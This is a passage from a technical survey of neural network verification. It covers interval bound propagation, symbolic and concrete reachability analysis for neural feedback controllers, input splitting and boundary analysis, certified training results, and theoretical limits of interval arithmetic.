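| Taylor model of degree 2 | [−¾, 2½] | [−2, 2] |
| Back-substitution | [0, 3] | [−2, 2] |
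| Exact range | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] |

Linear formulas also can't avoid the convexity barrier. If the input region is convex and R is defined by linear bounds on h in terms of x, then R is convex too, so in the example of the triangle with two spikes, R still allows the unreachable hidden vector (1, 1). Polynomial formulas can describe non-convex relations, but their remainders may still include unreachable points.

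The interface can also become very large. For a layer of 10,000 neurons and a colour image with 3,072 input values, upper and lower linear bounds in terms of the inputs take about 61 million numbers, or roughly 250 megabytes per image. Back-substitution for a few output properties needs only one row of coefficients per bound, but computing the ranges of later ReLUs requires many more rows. In affine arithmetic, the noise symbols accumulate, and reducing their number reintroduces wrapping.

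### What happens to modularity

A plain interface set keeps the two proofs independent. If someone retrains the earlier part, the proof for the later part remains valid as long as the new outputs stay in I. Exact formulas don't allow this, because retraining changes their coefficients. The formulas also depend on the input region, because the lines used for each ReLU depend on that neuron's range. They are therefore guaranteed only for the region they were computed from and its subsets, whereas a stored template can cover queries from many regions.

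Tolerances can restore some independence. In the linear example, the specification could require h₁ to stay within 0.1 of x₁ + x₂, and h₂ within 0.1 of x₁ − x₂. It follows that y₁ stays within 0.2 of 2x₁, so it lies in [−2.2, 2.2]. This proof holds for any replacement that meets the specification. But the replacement has to compute nearly the same function as the original, which is a much stronger requirement than keeping its outputs inside a box.

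Formulas can also reveal how the earlier part works. For a linear layer, the coefficients are the weights, which a supplier may not want to publish. Back-substitution requires closer cooperation, because the earlier part has to compute a new bound for every combination of hidden values that the later proof needs.

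## What happens when the same network is applied again and again?

Many networks that people want to verify are controllers. A controller reads the state of a physical system, such as a car's position and speed, and computes a steering or braking command. A moment later it reads the new state and computes the next command. The controller and the physical system together form a neural feedback system.

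If xₜ is the state at step t and u is the network, a standard model of the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + δ(F(xₜ) + Bu(xₜ) + eₜ).

Here δ is the length of a time step, F describes how the system moves without commands, the matrix B determines which state variables a command affects, and eₜ is a small disturbance. The verifier has to prove that no permitted starting state leads to an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Some specifications also require the system to reach a goal.

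Unrolling the loop over the whole horizon gives a deep network that repeats the same block. The analysis can be cut at any boundary between time steps, and a longer horizon makes the network deeper.

### Concrete and symbolic reachability

*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of computing the reachable states. Concrete reachability computes a plain set, usually a box, after every time step and starts the next step from that set alone. Symbolic reachability keeps the formulas or constraints that link several consecutive steps, and computes a plain set only at the end. The formulas can be any of those described earlier, including the Taylor models of POLAR-Express.

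Consider a vehicle with position p and velocity v, both between −1 and 1 at the start. In each step, the position changes by v and the velocity by the command u:

p′ = p + v, v′ = v + u.

The controller has a single ReLU and computes u = 100 − ReLU(p + v + 100). As long as p + v is at least −100, the ReLU is on and u equals −p − v, so v′ = −p.

After one step, p′ lies in [−2, 2] and v′ in [−1, 1]. Concrete reachability keeps only this box, so for the second step it computes p″ = p′ + v′ and gets [−3, 3]. Symbolic reachability substitutes the formulas first:

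p″ = (p + v) + (−p) = v,

which lies in [−1, 1]. To reach p″ = 3, the vehicle would need p′ = 2 and v′ = 1. But p′ is 2 only if p and v are both 1, and then v′ is −1.

Both methods treat each step exactly, so all of the excess comes from enclosing the set in a box between steps. After six steps every state is back where it started, but the concrete range for the position has grown from ±1 to ±21, passing through ±2, ±3, ±5, ±8 and ±13.

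### OVERT's hybrid schedule

Symbolic reachability becomes slow over long horizons. Sidrane and colleagues note that each extra step adds about as many constraints as the one before, and the time needed to solve the whole problem can grow much faster than the number of constraints. OVERT therefore divides the horizon into stretches. For a stretch of n steps, it proceeds as follows:

1. Starting from the current box, compute a concrete box for each step of the stretch except the last.
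2. On each box, bound the nonlinear parts of the motion, such as sines and cosines, above and below by piecewise linear functions.
3. Combine these bounds and n copies of the controller into one mixed-integer program. Solve it for the smallest and largest value of each state variable at step n.
4. Start the next stretch from the resulting box.

The symbolic computation doesn't start from the concrete boxes, but it uses them as back-substitution uses neuron ranges, so loose boxes still make the result looser. The program represents every ReLU exactly, so the other source of excess is the box at the end of each stretch.

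The example shows how much the placement of those boxes matters. The table gives the ranges after six steps.

| Steps at which the verifier draws a box | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | ±21 | ±13 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | ±3 | ±5 |
| 4 and 6 | ±1 | ±3 |
| 3 and 6 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 6 only | ±1 | ±1 |

Boxing the reachable set at steps 3 and 6 adds no over-approximation, because three steps turn (p, v) into (−p, −v), which maps the starting square onto itself. Boxing at steps 4 and 6 gives a looser result even though the first symbolic stretch is longer, so a longer stretch doesn't guarantee a tighter result at a given step.

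OVERT can also check directly whether any permitted starting state leads to an unsafe state at step t, instead of computing a set and comparing it with the unsafe region. This loses less precision because the final reachable set doesn't have to be enclosed in a box, though the program still grows with t.

### Refining only where a constraint is at risk

A fixed schedule ignores the property that the verifier has to prove. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, start from the observation that a loose box does no harm unless it touches the unsafe region. Their method, CARV, takes concrete steps by default:

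1. Compute the next box from the current one.
2. If the box contains no unsafe state, keep it and continue.
3. Otherwise, look back over at most k steps for a box that came from a symbolic computation, or for the starting set. Recompute the current box symbolically from there.
4. If that isn't enough, go back to the start and build a chain of symbolic boxes k steps apart, ending at the current step.
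5. If the last box still touches the unsafe region, give up.

Rober and How compared CARV with fully symbolic reachability, a fixed hybrid schedule, and concrete reachability with the starting region divided into small pieces. All four methods used the same software to compute linear bounds. The first test system was a double integrator, which has a position and a velocity like the vehicle above, over 30 steps. The second was a ground robot with three state variables that has to pass two round obstacles in 52 steps.

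| Method | Double integrator | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, divided starting region | 21 s | 540 s |
| Fully symbolic | 29 s | out of memory |
| Fixed hybrid schedule | not proved (1.8 s) | not proved (9.7 s) |
| CARV | 3.1 s | 9.3 s |

For the robot, the concrete method needed 648 pieces, which took 33,696 one-step computations and all 32 gigabytes of the computer's memory. The fully symbolic method produced equally tight sets but ran out of memory after 40 steps. CARV needed no symbolic steps until step 35, when a box first touched the second obstacle.

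Rober and How tried stretches of 6 to 24 steps. The fixed schedule proved the robot safe only at 8, while CARV did so at every tested length from 8 up. The fixed schedule fills the gaps between symbolic boxes with concrete boxes. The concrete boxes grow over more steps when the gaps are longer, which probably explains the schedule's failures above 8.

They also enlarged the obstacles to see how much room for error each method had. The fixed schedule had succeeded at only one length, and there it failed when the radii grew by 0.002. The divided concrete method succeeded up to an increase of 0.11, CARV with k = 10 up to 0.20, and CARV with k = 24 up to 0.29. No method that uses boxes could have succeeded beyond 0.33, so with long symbolic steps CARV added little error beyond what boxes make unavoidable.

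### Polyhedral enclosures

The mixed-integer approach can also drop dependencies within a single time step. For example, a unicycle model of a car moves at each step by its speed times the cosine of its heading. OVERT rewrites such products with logarithms and exponentials and keeps every intermediate quantity as a variable in the program. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the whole product from above and below with flat pieces over a grid of states. The resulting tool, OvertPoly, tracks fewer relations, but its bounds are somewhat looser.

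They compared it with OVERTVerify, the verifier built on OVERT. The volumes in the table are those of the final boxes.

| System | State variables | Steps | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 0.0527 (1.1 s) | 0.0524 (0.7 s) |
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.0134 (12 s) | 0.0132 (111 s) |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.666 (562 s) | 0.643 (984 s) |
| Unicycle car | 4 | 50 | 0.0000156 (3,941 s) | 0.0000098 (16,348 s) |

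Concrete steps were enough to prove the first three systems safe. For the unicycle car, both tools used five symbolic stretches of ten steps each. Akinwande and colleagues give no concrete result for the car over the same horizon, so we can't tell from the table how much the symbolic steps helped. The table does show the effect of dropping relations within a step. OvertPoly, which drops them, produced a final box for the car 60% larger than the other tool's, but took a quarter of the time.

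The size of the box also depends on how OvertPoly multiplies bounds. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two factors of a product separately. Replacing it with McCormick envelopes, four linear inequalities that relate the product to its factors, made the car's box 56% smaller after five steps and took 24 seconds instead of 20.

One experiment on a six-variable model of an aircraft's attitude increased the symbolic stretch from 1 to 20 steps. OVERTVerify exceeded a three-hour limit at three steps. OvertPoly stayed under the limit even at 20, but by then its sets were several orders of magnitude looser than OVERTVerify's. Small over-approximations within each step can therefore build up even when the steps are linked symbolically.

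The comparison with zonotopes is less settled. Akinwande and colleagues reported that CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes here, failed on the cart and the car. *Closing the Loop* reports that CORA solved both, in 2 and 13 seconds, with set options taken from the tool's own competition scripts. The earlier failures are therefore poor evidence against zonotopes.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

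A verifier can also work backward from the end of the horizon. For a safety property, it computes all the states from which the system might enter the unsafe region and checks that no permitted starting state is among them. Over-approximating this set is sound because it can only add states.

To prove that a system reaches a goal, the verifier needs the set of states from which the system is certain to get there, whatever the disturbances. It has to under-approximate this set, because an over-approximation could include states from which the system might miss the goal, and so would be unsound.

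*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between concrete and symbolic steps to backward analysis. A concrete analysis finds a box of possible predecessors, treats it as the new target and repeats. A symbolic analysis links several steps in a single program. The hybrid version runs the concrete analysis first and uses its boxes to limit the states in the symbolic program.

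Backward steps are also difficult because the verifier needs a rough estimate of the earlier states before it can bound the controller or the motion, and the purpose of the step is to find those states. It therefore starts with the whole region in which the system operates, which makes the bounds very loose. Akinwande and colleagues tighten them by repetition. The verifier computes a first box of predecessors, recomputes the bounds over that box to get a smaller one, and repeats this until the volume barely changes. They adapted this refinement from a method for linear motion.

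The table shows the volumes of the sets that might reach the target after five symbolic backward steps, for medium-sized controllers. HyBReach-MILP is an earlier tool.

| System | HyBReach-MILP | New method, no refinement | New method, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 0.139 (1.1 s) | 0.157 (2.6 s) | 0.041 (5.2 s) |
| Unicycle car | 1,700 (4,981 s) | 151 (55 s) | 42 (125 s) |
| Aircraft attitude | 373,000 (1,903 s) | 25,700 (91 s) | 125 (1,060 s) |

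HyBReach-MILP often reached the time limit and reported the bounds it had by then, so part of its excess on the harder systems comes from running out of time. The two columns for the new method give a cleaner comparison. On the aircraft model, refinement made the set about 200 times smaller with the same number of symbolic steps.

To find states that are certain to reach a goal, their most successful method overall samples points from the larger set and keeps those that a forward analysis proves will reach it. The method then looks for a large box inside the convex hull of these points, and another forward analysis has to prove that every state in the box reaches the goal. On the car and the aircraft, the older tool BURNS found no usable set, while the new methods always found one. On the cart, BURNS found larger sets but didn't certify them.

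FABRIC runs a forward analysis for most of the horizon and a backward one for the rest, then compares the sets where they meet. For the unicycle car, with 50 steps, it used 47 forward steps, in symbolic stretches of ten or seven steps, and 3 backward steps. Forward analysis alone took between 1,158 and 2,928 seconds, depending on the size of the controller. FABRIC took 260 to 409 seconds for the safety property and 261 to 385 for the goal. Forward analysis needs only one run for both properties, so its time should be compared with the sum of FABRIC's two times. On that basis, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast.

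FABRIC was slower overall on the other systems. On the cart, it took at least 6 seconds for one property, compared with about 2 or 3 seconds for forward analysis. On the aircraft, over ten steps, it was about 1.7 times as fast as forward analysis at proving safety but slower at proving the goal, and proving both took up to twice as long. Akinwande and colleagues ran the backward part symbolically throughout, so these results don't show how much worse concrete backward steps would have been.

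### Linear bounds over the whole horizon

*Closing the Loop*, from September 2026, replaces the mixed-integer program with the linear bounds and case splitting that the strongest verifiers use for single networks. Its tool, CLIPPER, works in stages:

1. A concrete pass computes a box for every time step.
2. Over these boxes, CLIPPER chooses linear bounds for the motion and for the controller's activation functions.
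3. If a box fails its check, a symbolic pass substitutes the bounds backwards until only the initial state and the disturbances e₀, e₁ and so on remain. Each step's disturbance keeps its own symbol.
4. If the result is still too loose, CLIPPER divides the problem in two and tries again. It can split the range of a state variable at any time step, or the input range of a neuron.

As in affine arithmetic, the separate symbols let different effects of the same disturbance cancel later. When CLIPPER splits a state in the middle of the horizon, the new linear bounds hold only for trajectories that pass through that part of the range, so it has to recompute the concrete boxes from there for each part separately.

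The tests used 12 problems from the 2025 edition of an annual competition. CLIPPER solved 10, CORA 8, and the interval tool immrax 7, while OvertPoly, OVERTVerify and CROWN-Reach each solved 4. For the four problems whose specifications are false, "solved" means the tool computed its reachable sets. The table gives times for some of the problems.

| System | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
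|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 12 s | 60 s |
| Cart | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 562 s | 2 s |
| Unicycle car | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 3,941 s | 13 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | unsupported | unsolved |
| Airplane (false specification) | 12 | 20 | 15 s | unsupported | unsolved |
| Navigation, ordinary controller | 4 | 30 | 865 s | unsupported | 265 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | unsolved | unsupported | unsolved |

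CLIPPER still outputs a box at each step, and *Closing the Loop* attributes CLIPPER's slower times on the car and the navigating robot to wrapping. As these vehicles turn, their reachable sets rotate, much like Moore's square. CORA's zonotopes can rotate with the sets, while CLIPPER has to split the problem into more pieces. CORA also produced the smallest final set on six problems, and CLIPPER did so on two.

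Splitting states in the middle of the horizon, rather than only the starting region, made the final sets 1.4 times smaller for the car and 1.7 times smaller for the aircraft. Both methods used 96 pieces, but splitting mid-horizon took 15% to 25% longer. No experiment compares set sizes with and without the symbolic pass, so we can't tell from these results how much it contributes.

*Closing the Loop* also tests a much larger network, in a simulated emergency braking system. The state is only the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed, but a convolutional network first turns the distance into a simulated camera image and then computes the braking force from it. Earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak divided the possible states into 10,000 cells, analysed up to three control steps symbolically, and left 3,868 cells undecided for this controller. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of them safe. One of the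 three arguments it used depends only on the physics of braking, not on the network, so this total doesn't measure the benefit of symbolic steps either.

### When a verifier can afford to drop dependencies

The comparison by Rober and How is the most direct evidence, because all four methods used the same bounds on the same systems. It suggests that a verifier can drop dependencies wherever the resulting box still satisfies the property being checked, and go back to recover them if a later check fails. Most of the robot's path was far enough from the obstacles for this to work. The OvertPoly results are consistent with this, since concrete steps were enough for three of the four systems.

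Rober and How found that every tested value of k above the smallest successful one also worked, but they haven't proved that this always holds. The six-step example gives a reason for caution, because moving a box from step 3 to step 4 tripled the width of the velocity range at step 6.

A fully symbolic analysis isn't always the best use of time. Memory and solver time are limited, and the looser bounds in OvertPoly's 20-step stretches show that precision also depends on what the verifier keeps within each step.

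### Why a single deep network is harder

Splitting the analysis between time steps in these systems means bounding 2 to 12 variables, whereas splitting it at a hidden layer can mean bounding thousands. Dividing the robot's starting region into 648 pieces already took a lot of computation with three variables, so dividing the box that bounds a wide hidden layer's values in the same way is infeasible.

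Feedback systems can also be checked at every step, because each intermediate state is a real position or speed and the specification defines which states are unsafe. CARV can therefore check early whether a box is good enough. A classifier's specification covers only its output, so if the final box is too loose, the verifier still has to identify which of the earlier boxes caused the failure.

Repeating the same map also helps. In the vehicle example, a three-step schedule works for as long as the loop runs. Lohner's QR method benefits similarly. But the layers of a deep network usually have different weights and often different widths, so a schedule that suits one group of layers may not suit the next.

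Feedback can also shrink errors. Suppose each step of the vehicle example also multiplied both state variables by a factor s. The true set would shrink over time for any s below 1. The concrete boxes would scale by about 1.618s per step in the long run, so they would shrink only if s were below about 0.618. In the error recursion, a strongly stable loop has Lipschitz constants small enough that the contraction outweighs the new excess at each cut. A controller that steers towards a target often brings nearby states closer together, but a classifier may have to separate images that differ only slightly.

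The choice of controller can greatly change the size of the final box. Akinwande and colleagues trained new controllers with the same layer sizes for two of the systems in the OvertPoly tests. The cart's final box became 360 times smaller, and the unicycle car's became more than two million times larger. Part of each change may come from a change in the true reachable sets, which also depend on the controller.

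Finally, most of these controllers are small. The unicycle car's controller has 500 neurons, and only 7 were unstable in CLIPPER's first pass. CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of the 12 problems. Most of the error came from the bounds on the car's motion. In a deep network with no physical system attached, the activation functions cause the error instead, and there are far more of them to split.

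## What helps when the interface must stay a plain set?

Some interfaces can't include formulas, such as a supplier's list of upper and lower limits or a template stored for many queries. CoVeNN works within this restriction by computing boxes and then proving tighter ones. A verifier can also divide the input region into pieces or analyse only its boundary, and a developer can train or build the network so that boxes fit it better.

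### Splitting the input region

IBP loses less on a smaller input box. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, prove that for a network with L layers

excess width ≤ γ × input width, where γ = ξᴸ‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖.

The excess width is the width of the IBP box minus that of the smallest correct box. The number ξ is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for a ReLU), and ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W.

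In the small network, γ is 2 × 2 = 4 and the inputs are 2 wide, so the bound on the excess is 8. The actual excess in y₁ is 2. The bound is loose because the proof bounds the width of the whole IBP box without subtracting the width of the true output range.

Since γ stays the same for smaller regions, splitting has a predictable effect. If a verifier cuts every side of the input box into k equal parts, each piece's output box reaches at most γ/k times the original input width past the true range at either end. The same holds for the box around all the pieces' outputs. Halving each side therefore halves the guaranteed error. In the small network, the actual excess shrinks at the same rate:

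| Parts per side | Pieces | IBP range for y₁ | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | [0, 4] | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | [0, 3] | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | [0, 2.5] | 0.5 |
| 8 | 64 | [0, 2.25] | 0.25 |

Four pieces are enough to prove that y₁ never exceeds 3, which the verifier couldn't prove with a single box at the cut. The interface is still a plain set, now stored as a list of boxes. The two largest, [0, 2] × [0, 1] and [0, 1] × [0, 2], form an L that leaves out the unreachable corner (2, 2). Splitting the hidden box after the cut wouldn't help, because one of its pieces would still contain that corner.

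The verifier can get the same bound of 3 with two pieces instead of four by halving only the range of x₂. Halving only the range of x₁ leaves the bound at 4, because the excess comes from x₂, which reaches y₁ along two paths with opposite signs.

Splitting each side of a d-dimensional input box into k parts produces kᵈ pieces, so halving each side of a region with 784 pixels produces about 10²³⁶. Deeper networks can need even more pieces, because splitting reduces the excess only in proportion to k, while γ can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For five random orthogonal layers of 100 neurons, the IBP box was about 4,050 times as wide as the smallest box. To get within a factor of two, a verifier would have to cut each of the 100 sides into about 4,050 parts, and each further layer would multiply that number by 8.

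Splitting the input set works well when the network has few inputs, especially if the verifier chooses where to split. Xiang and colleagues first run the network on sample inputs and draw a box around the outputs. Any correct output box must contain this sampled box. If IBP's box for a piece lies inside the sampled box, that piece can't enlarge the final result, so the verifier doesn't split it. Otherwise it cuts the piece in half and tries again, until the pieces reach a minimum size.

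Xiang and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm from its two joint angles. Uniform splitting used 16,384 pieces and took 4.4 seconds. Splitting guided by 1,000 samples produced the same output box from 397 pieces in 0.14 seconds.

### Analysing only the boundary

A verifier can skip the interior of the input region if the network is a homeomorphism on that region. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022) state this condition in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*; it means that the network is continuous, never maps two inputs to the same output, and has a continuous inverse. Such a network maps the boundary of the region onto the boundary of the output set. If the outputs from the boundary all lie in a safe set without holes, the other outputs must lie there too.

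Liang and colleagues require the safe set to be simply connected, meaning any loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it. In three or more dimensions this isn't quite enough, because a hollow ball is simply connected and the remaining outputs could lie in the hollow. Boxes, zonotopes and convex polytopes have no cavities.

Some architectures guarantee the condition by design, including invertible residual networks and neural ODEs, which compute their output by solving a differential equation. For other networks, the verifier can bound the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. If interval bounds on the determinant exclude zero over the whole input box, the network never maps two inputs in the box to the same output. This test needs a smooth activation function, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks.

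Their first example has two inputs, five hidden tanh neurons and two outputs. IBP couldn't prove the property from the whole input square or from its four undivided edges. Proving it took 10,000 pieces when the square was split, 100 along each side, but 400 when only the edges were split, into 100 parts each.

This saving shrinks as the number of inputs grows. A d-dimensional box has 2d faces, each with kᵈ⁻¹ pieces, so boundary analysis reduces the number of pieces by a factor of k/(2d). With k = 100, that factor is 25 for two inputs but only 5 for ten. If k is smaller than 2d, the boundary has more pieces than the whole region.

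Boundary analysis also works with zonotopes. On a network with two inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 sigmoid neurons, DeepZ proved a property in 0.06 seconds by analyzing the region's boundary in 20 pieces. Analyzing the whole region took 64 pieces and 0.74 seconds.

If the condition fails on the full region, it may still hold on part of the interior, which the verifier can then skip. In an example with 40,000 pieces, Liang and colleagues had to propagate only 9,071. However, they ran the Jacobian test on all 40,000 to find which to skip, which offset part of the saving in computation.

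The method can also start at a hidden layer, as long as the part of the network it covers has as many outputs as inputs. Most classifiers don't meet this condition as a whole, because they reduce thousands of pixels to a few scores and so must map many images to the same output. Before passing the result to the next part, the verifier has to fill in the interior by enclosing the computed boundary in a set without holes, which is another re-abstraction.

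### Training a network so that boxes fit

If all weights are nonzero, the sign condition that makes IBP exact for a two-layer linear network forces every row of the product matrix to have the same sign pattern as the first row, or exactly the reverse. Under this condition, an input's effect on an output must have the same sign as the path through any hidden neuron. The path's sign is the sign of the weight into the neuron times the sign of the weight out of it. Only the second sign depends on which output is considered, so moving from one output to another either keeps the signs for all inputs or flips them all.

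For a classifier, this would mean that if brightening one pixel raises the score for "cat" and brightening another lowers it, the two pixels must have opposite effects on every other class. A ReLU network is less constrained, since different neurons are on for different images, but the example shows why tight boxes can reduce accuracy.

IBP training favours such weights because it computes its loss from the upper ends of the IBP box. Suppose an input reaches an output along two paths with weight products 3 and −2. The true effect is their sum, 1, but IBP adds their absolute values and gets 5. If the products were 1 and 0, the network would compute the same function, but the IBP total would be only 1 and the loss would be lower. Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks. Under certain conditions on how the exact and IBP widths respond to the weights, a small gradient step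 on the box's part of the loss does not lower the tightness, to first order.

They also compared several compromises between adversarial and IBP training. The table gives results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where "certified" means the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. COLT runs adversarial searches inside over-approximations of the hidden layers and doesn't use IBP. IBP-R trains adversarially and adds a weak penalty based on IBP bounds. SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial image instead of the full region.

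| Training | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

Accuracy falls steadily as tightness rises, and networks trained fully with IBP are 18 percentage points less accurate than adversarially trained ones. The networks with the tightest boxes also don't certify the most images. At ε = 8/255, however, SABR and IBP reach tightness above 0.95 and certify about 31% of images, while COLT and IBP-R certify less than 28%, so larger regions seem to need tighter boxes.

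The verifier that produced these certified shares splits the problem into cases and uses much tighter bounds than IBP, so the shares don't show how well a verifier would do with a box at a cut. A network with a tightness of 0.033 has layer-by-layer boxes about 30 times too wide, so it may be easy for such a verifier and still unsuitable for a box interface. Boxes at one or two cuts would lose less precision than boxes after every layer, but none of these experiments cut the network.

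Making the network wider helps a little, but making it deeper stops helping after about seven layers, as the earlier measurements of IBP-trained networks showed. When Mao and colleagues doubled the width of a seven-layer network, the certified share at ε = 2/255 rose from 60.9% to 62.0% with IBP-R and from 55.9% to 56.2% with IBP. At ε = 8/255, it rose from 34.1% to 35.0% with SABR but fell from 34.2% to 34.0% with IBP.

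### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

IBP gives the loosest of the usual bounds. Yet according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is still at the core of all the leading certified training methods. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to IBP bounds being relatively smooth, and so easier to optimize than tighter ones.

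Most recent methods combine an adversarial loss with an IBP loss and adjust the proportions. De Palma adds a teacher, a network with the same architecture trained only adversarially. The new network learns both to match the teacher's values just before the last layer and to keep its own IBP bounds tight. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, this raised accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and the share of images certified as robust from 63.5% to 64.4%.

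The teacher classified 88.2% of images correctly, and 73.3% correctly even under a standard set of attacks. But a verifier with up to ten minutes per image could prove robustness for only 1.2% of a 500-image sample. Certified training still lowered accuracy by between six and seven points at this ε. At 8/255 it lowered accuracy by 23 points, from the teacher's 78.2% to the new network's 55.1%.

Progress at the larger ε has been slow. In 2019, the best result Baader, Mirman and Vechev could cite was from Gowal and colleagues, who reached a 32.0% certified share and 49.5% accuracy with plain IBP. De Palma reports a 35.1% certified share and 55.2% accuracy. Networks built so that they can't increase distances do better on this benchmark, and De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation there. This design also addresses the error recursion directly, because a part that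 can't increase distances can't enlarge the excess it receives from a cut.

Part of the reported progress also came from uneven tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave four methods the same budget of 300 training runs per benchmark and searched for all the settings of each method at which neither accuracy nor the certified share can rise without lowering the other. At ε = 2/255, the older CROWN-IBP gained almost six points of accuracy over its best published results. SABR and the newer MTL-IBP were still ahead, by more than earlier work had suggested. At 8/255, all four methods performed similarly, and plain IBP was among the best choices when accuracy comes first.

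Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune these methods on the same test images they use to report results. When the team tuned on separate images, every method did worse, so the published figures are somewhat too high. The team recommends that future work aim for networks that verifiers can check with little compute, instead of relying on ever longer verification runs. Such networks would also suit box interfaces.

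### Networks for which boxes are almost exact

Two networks can compute the same function and give very different boxes. Consider a function that equals 1 for negative x, falls to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 0. Both of these formulas compute it:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x in [0, 2], interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the first expression the range [−1, 2] because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent. It gives the second expression the exact range, [0, 1].

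The same trick works on the small network. Appending 2 − ReLU(2 − y₁) leaves the output unchanged for every permitted input and tightens IBP's range from [0, 4] to the exact [0, 2]. Choosing 2 requires already knowing the true maximum, as with the clipping neurons that make convex relaxations exact.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for every continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. A single point counts as a box of width zero, so the network also approximates f to within δ.

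Their construction has three steps:

1. Cut the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2, so that f is its minimum plus the sum of the slices.
2. Approximate each slice by adding up "bumps". A bump is a small network that outputs 1 on one block of a fine grid and drops to 0 before the neighbouring grid points.
3. Clip the sum for each slice to the range from 0 to 1, so that IBP's error in one slice can't exceed the slice's height.

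For a given input box, IBP is exact on slices well below the lowest value of f or well above the highest. Slices well inside the true range actually take both 0 and 1. Only a few slices near the ends of the range can add excess.

The network can be enormous. A grid with 100 cells per side has 5,050 possible intervals along each axis, so with two inputs about 25 million blocks may need a bump. This number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In effect, the construction stores a division of the input region in the network's weights, so splitting adds to the size of the network instead of the verifier's work.

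Baader and colleagues don't give a training method. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extends the theorem to other activation functions and shows that no efficient general procedure for constructing such networks exists. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) covers networks that compute with rounded numbers, as real computers do.

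### Why the limits don't contradict the theorem

Mirman, Baader and Vechev, who also proved the approximation theorem, prove a result that seems to contradict it in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021). The task is to find a network that is negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0, with IBP proving the correct sign on the interval of radius ε around each point. They show that a single ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, cannot do this for every ε below 1.

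The proof goes as follows:

1. The network must be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity it equals 0 at −1. In the same way, it equals 0 at 1.
2. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network on a line takes the same value at two points, IBP's range already includes that value on some interval strictly between them.
3. Here, that interval lies strictly between −1 and 1, so it fits inside an interval of some radius ε < 1 around 0. IBP's range there includes 0, so IBP can't prove that the network is positive.

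The simplest candidate is 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|. Its true minimum on [−ε, ε] is 1 − ε, but IBP gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε, so it proves that the function is positive only when ε is below ½.

The approximation theorem gives other networks that do better. One that approximates 1 − |x| to within δ has an IBP lower bound of at least 1 − ε − δ, which is positive for every radius ε below 1 − δ. For ε = 0.99, δ = 0.005 is enough. As ε approaches 1, the true minimum approaches 0 and δ has to shrink with it, so no single network works for every radius below 1, although some network works for each.

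The three-point result therefore applies only when the regions may come arbitrarily close to touching. Mirman and colleagues present it as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. That explanation seems weak, because robustness tests fix ε in advance.

Their second result is for a fixed radius α and points spaced 2 apart on a line with alternating signs. If there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, IBP cannot prove their signs with radius α for any ReLU network with one hidden layer. This limit is reached at 9 points for α = ½ and 25 for α = 0.1.

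Cancellation is again the cause. The function has to turn at every point, and in a network with one hidden layer, each turn requires neurons whose slopes offset those of the neurons already active. The sum of the absolute slopes therefore keeps growing while the true slope stays moderate, and IBP's error at a point is proportional to that sum.

One hidden layer is still enough to classify any such set of points correctly on all the intervals, but IBP can't prove that the classification is correct. Mirman and colleagues credit Wang's work with showing that two hidden layers are enough for the approximation theorem, so a second layer removes this limitation. An extra layer can therefore make boxes tighter if its weights clip the excess instead of adding to it.
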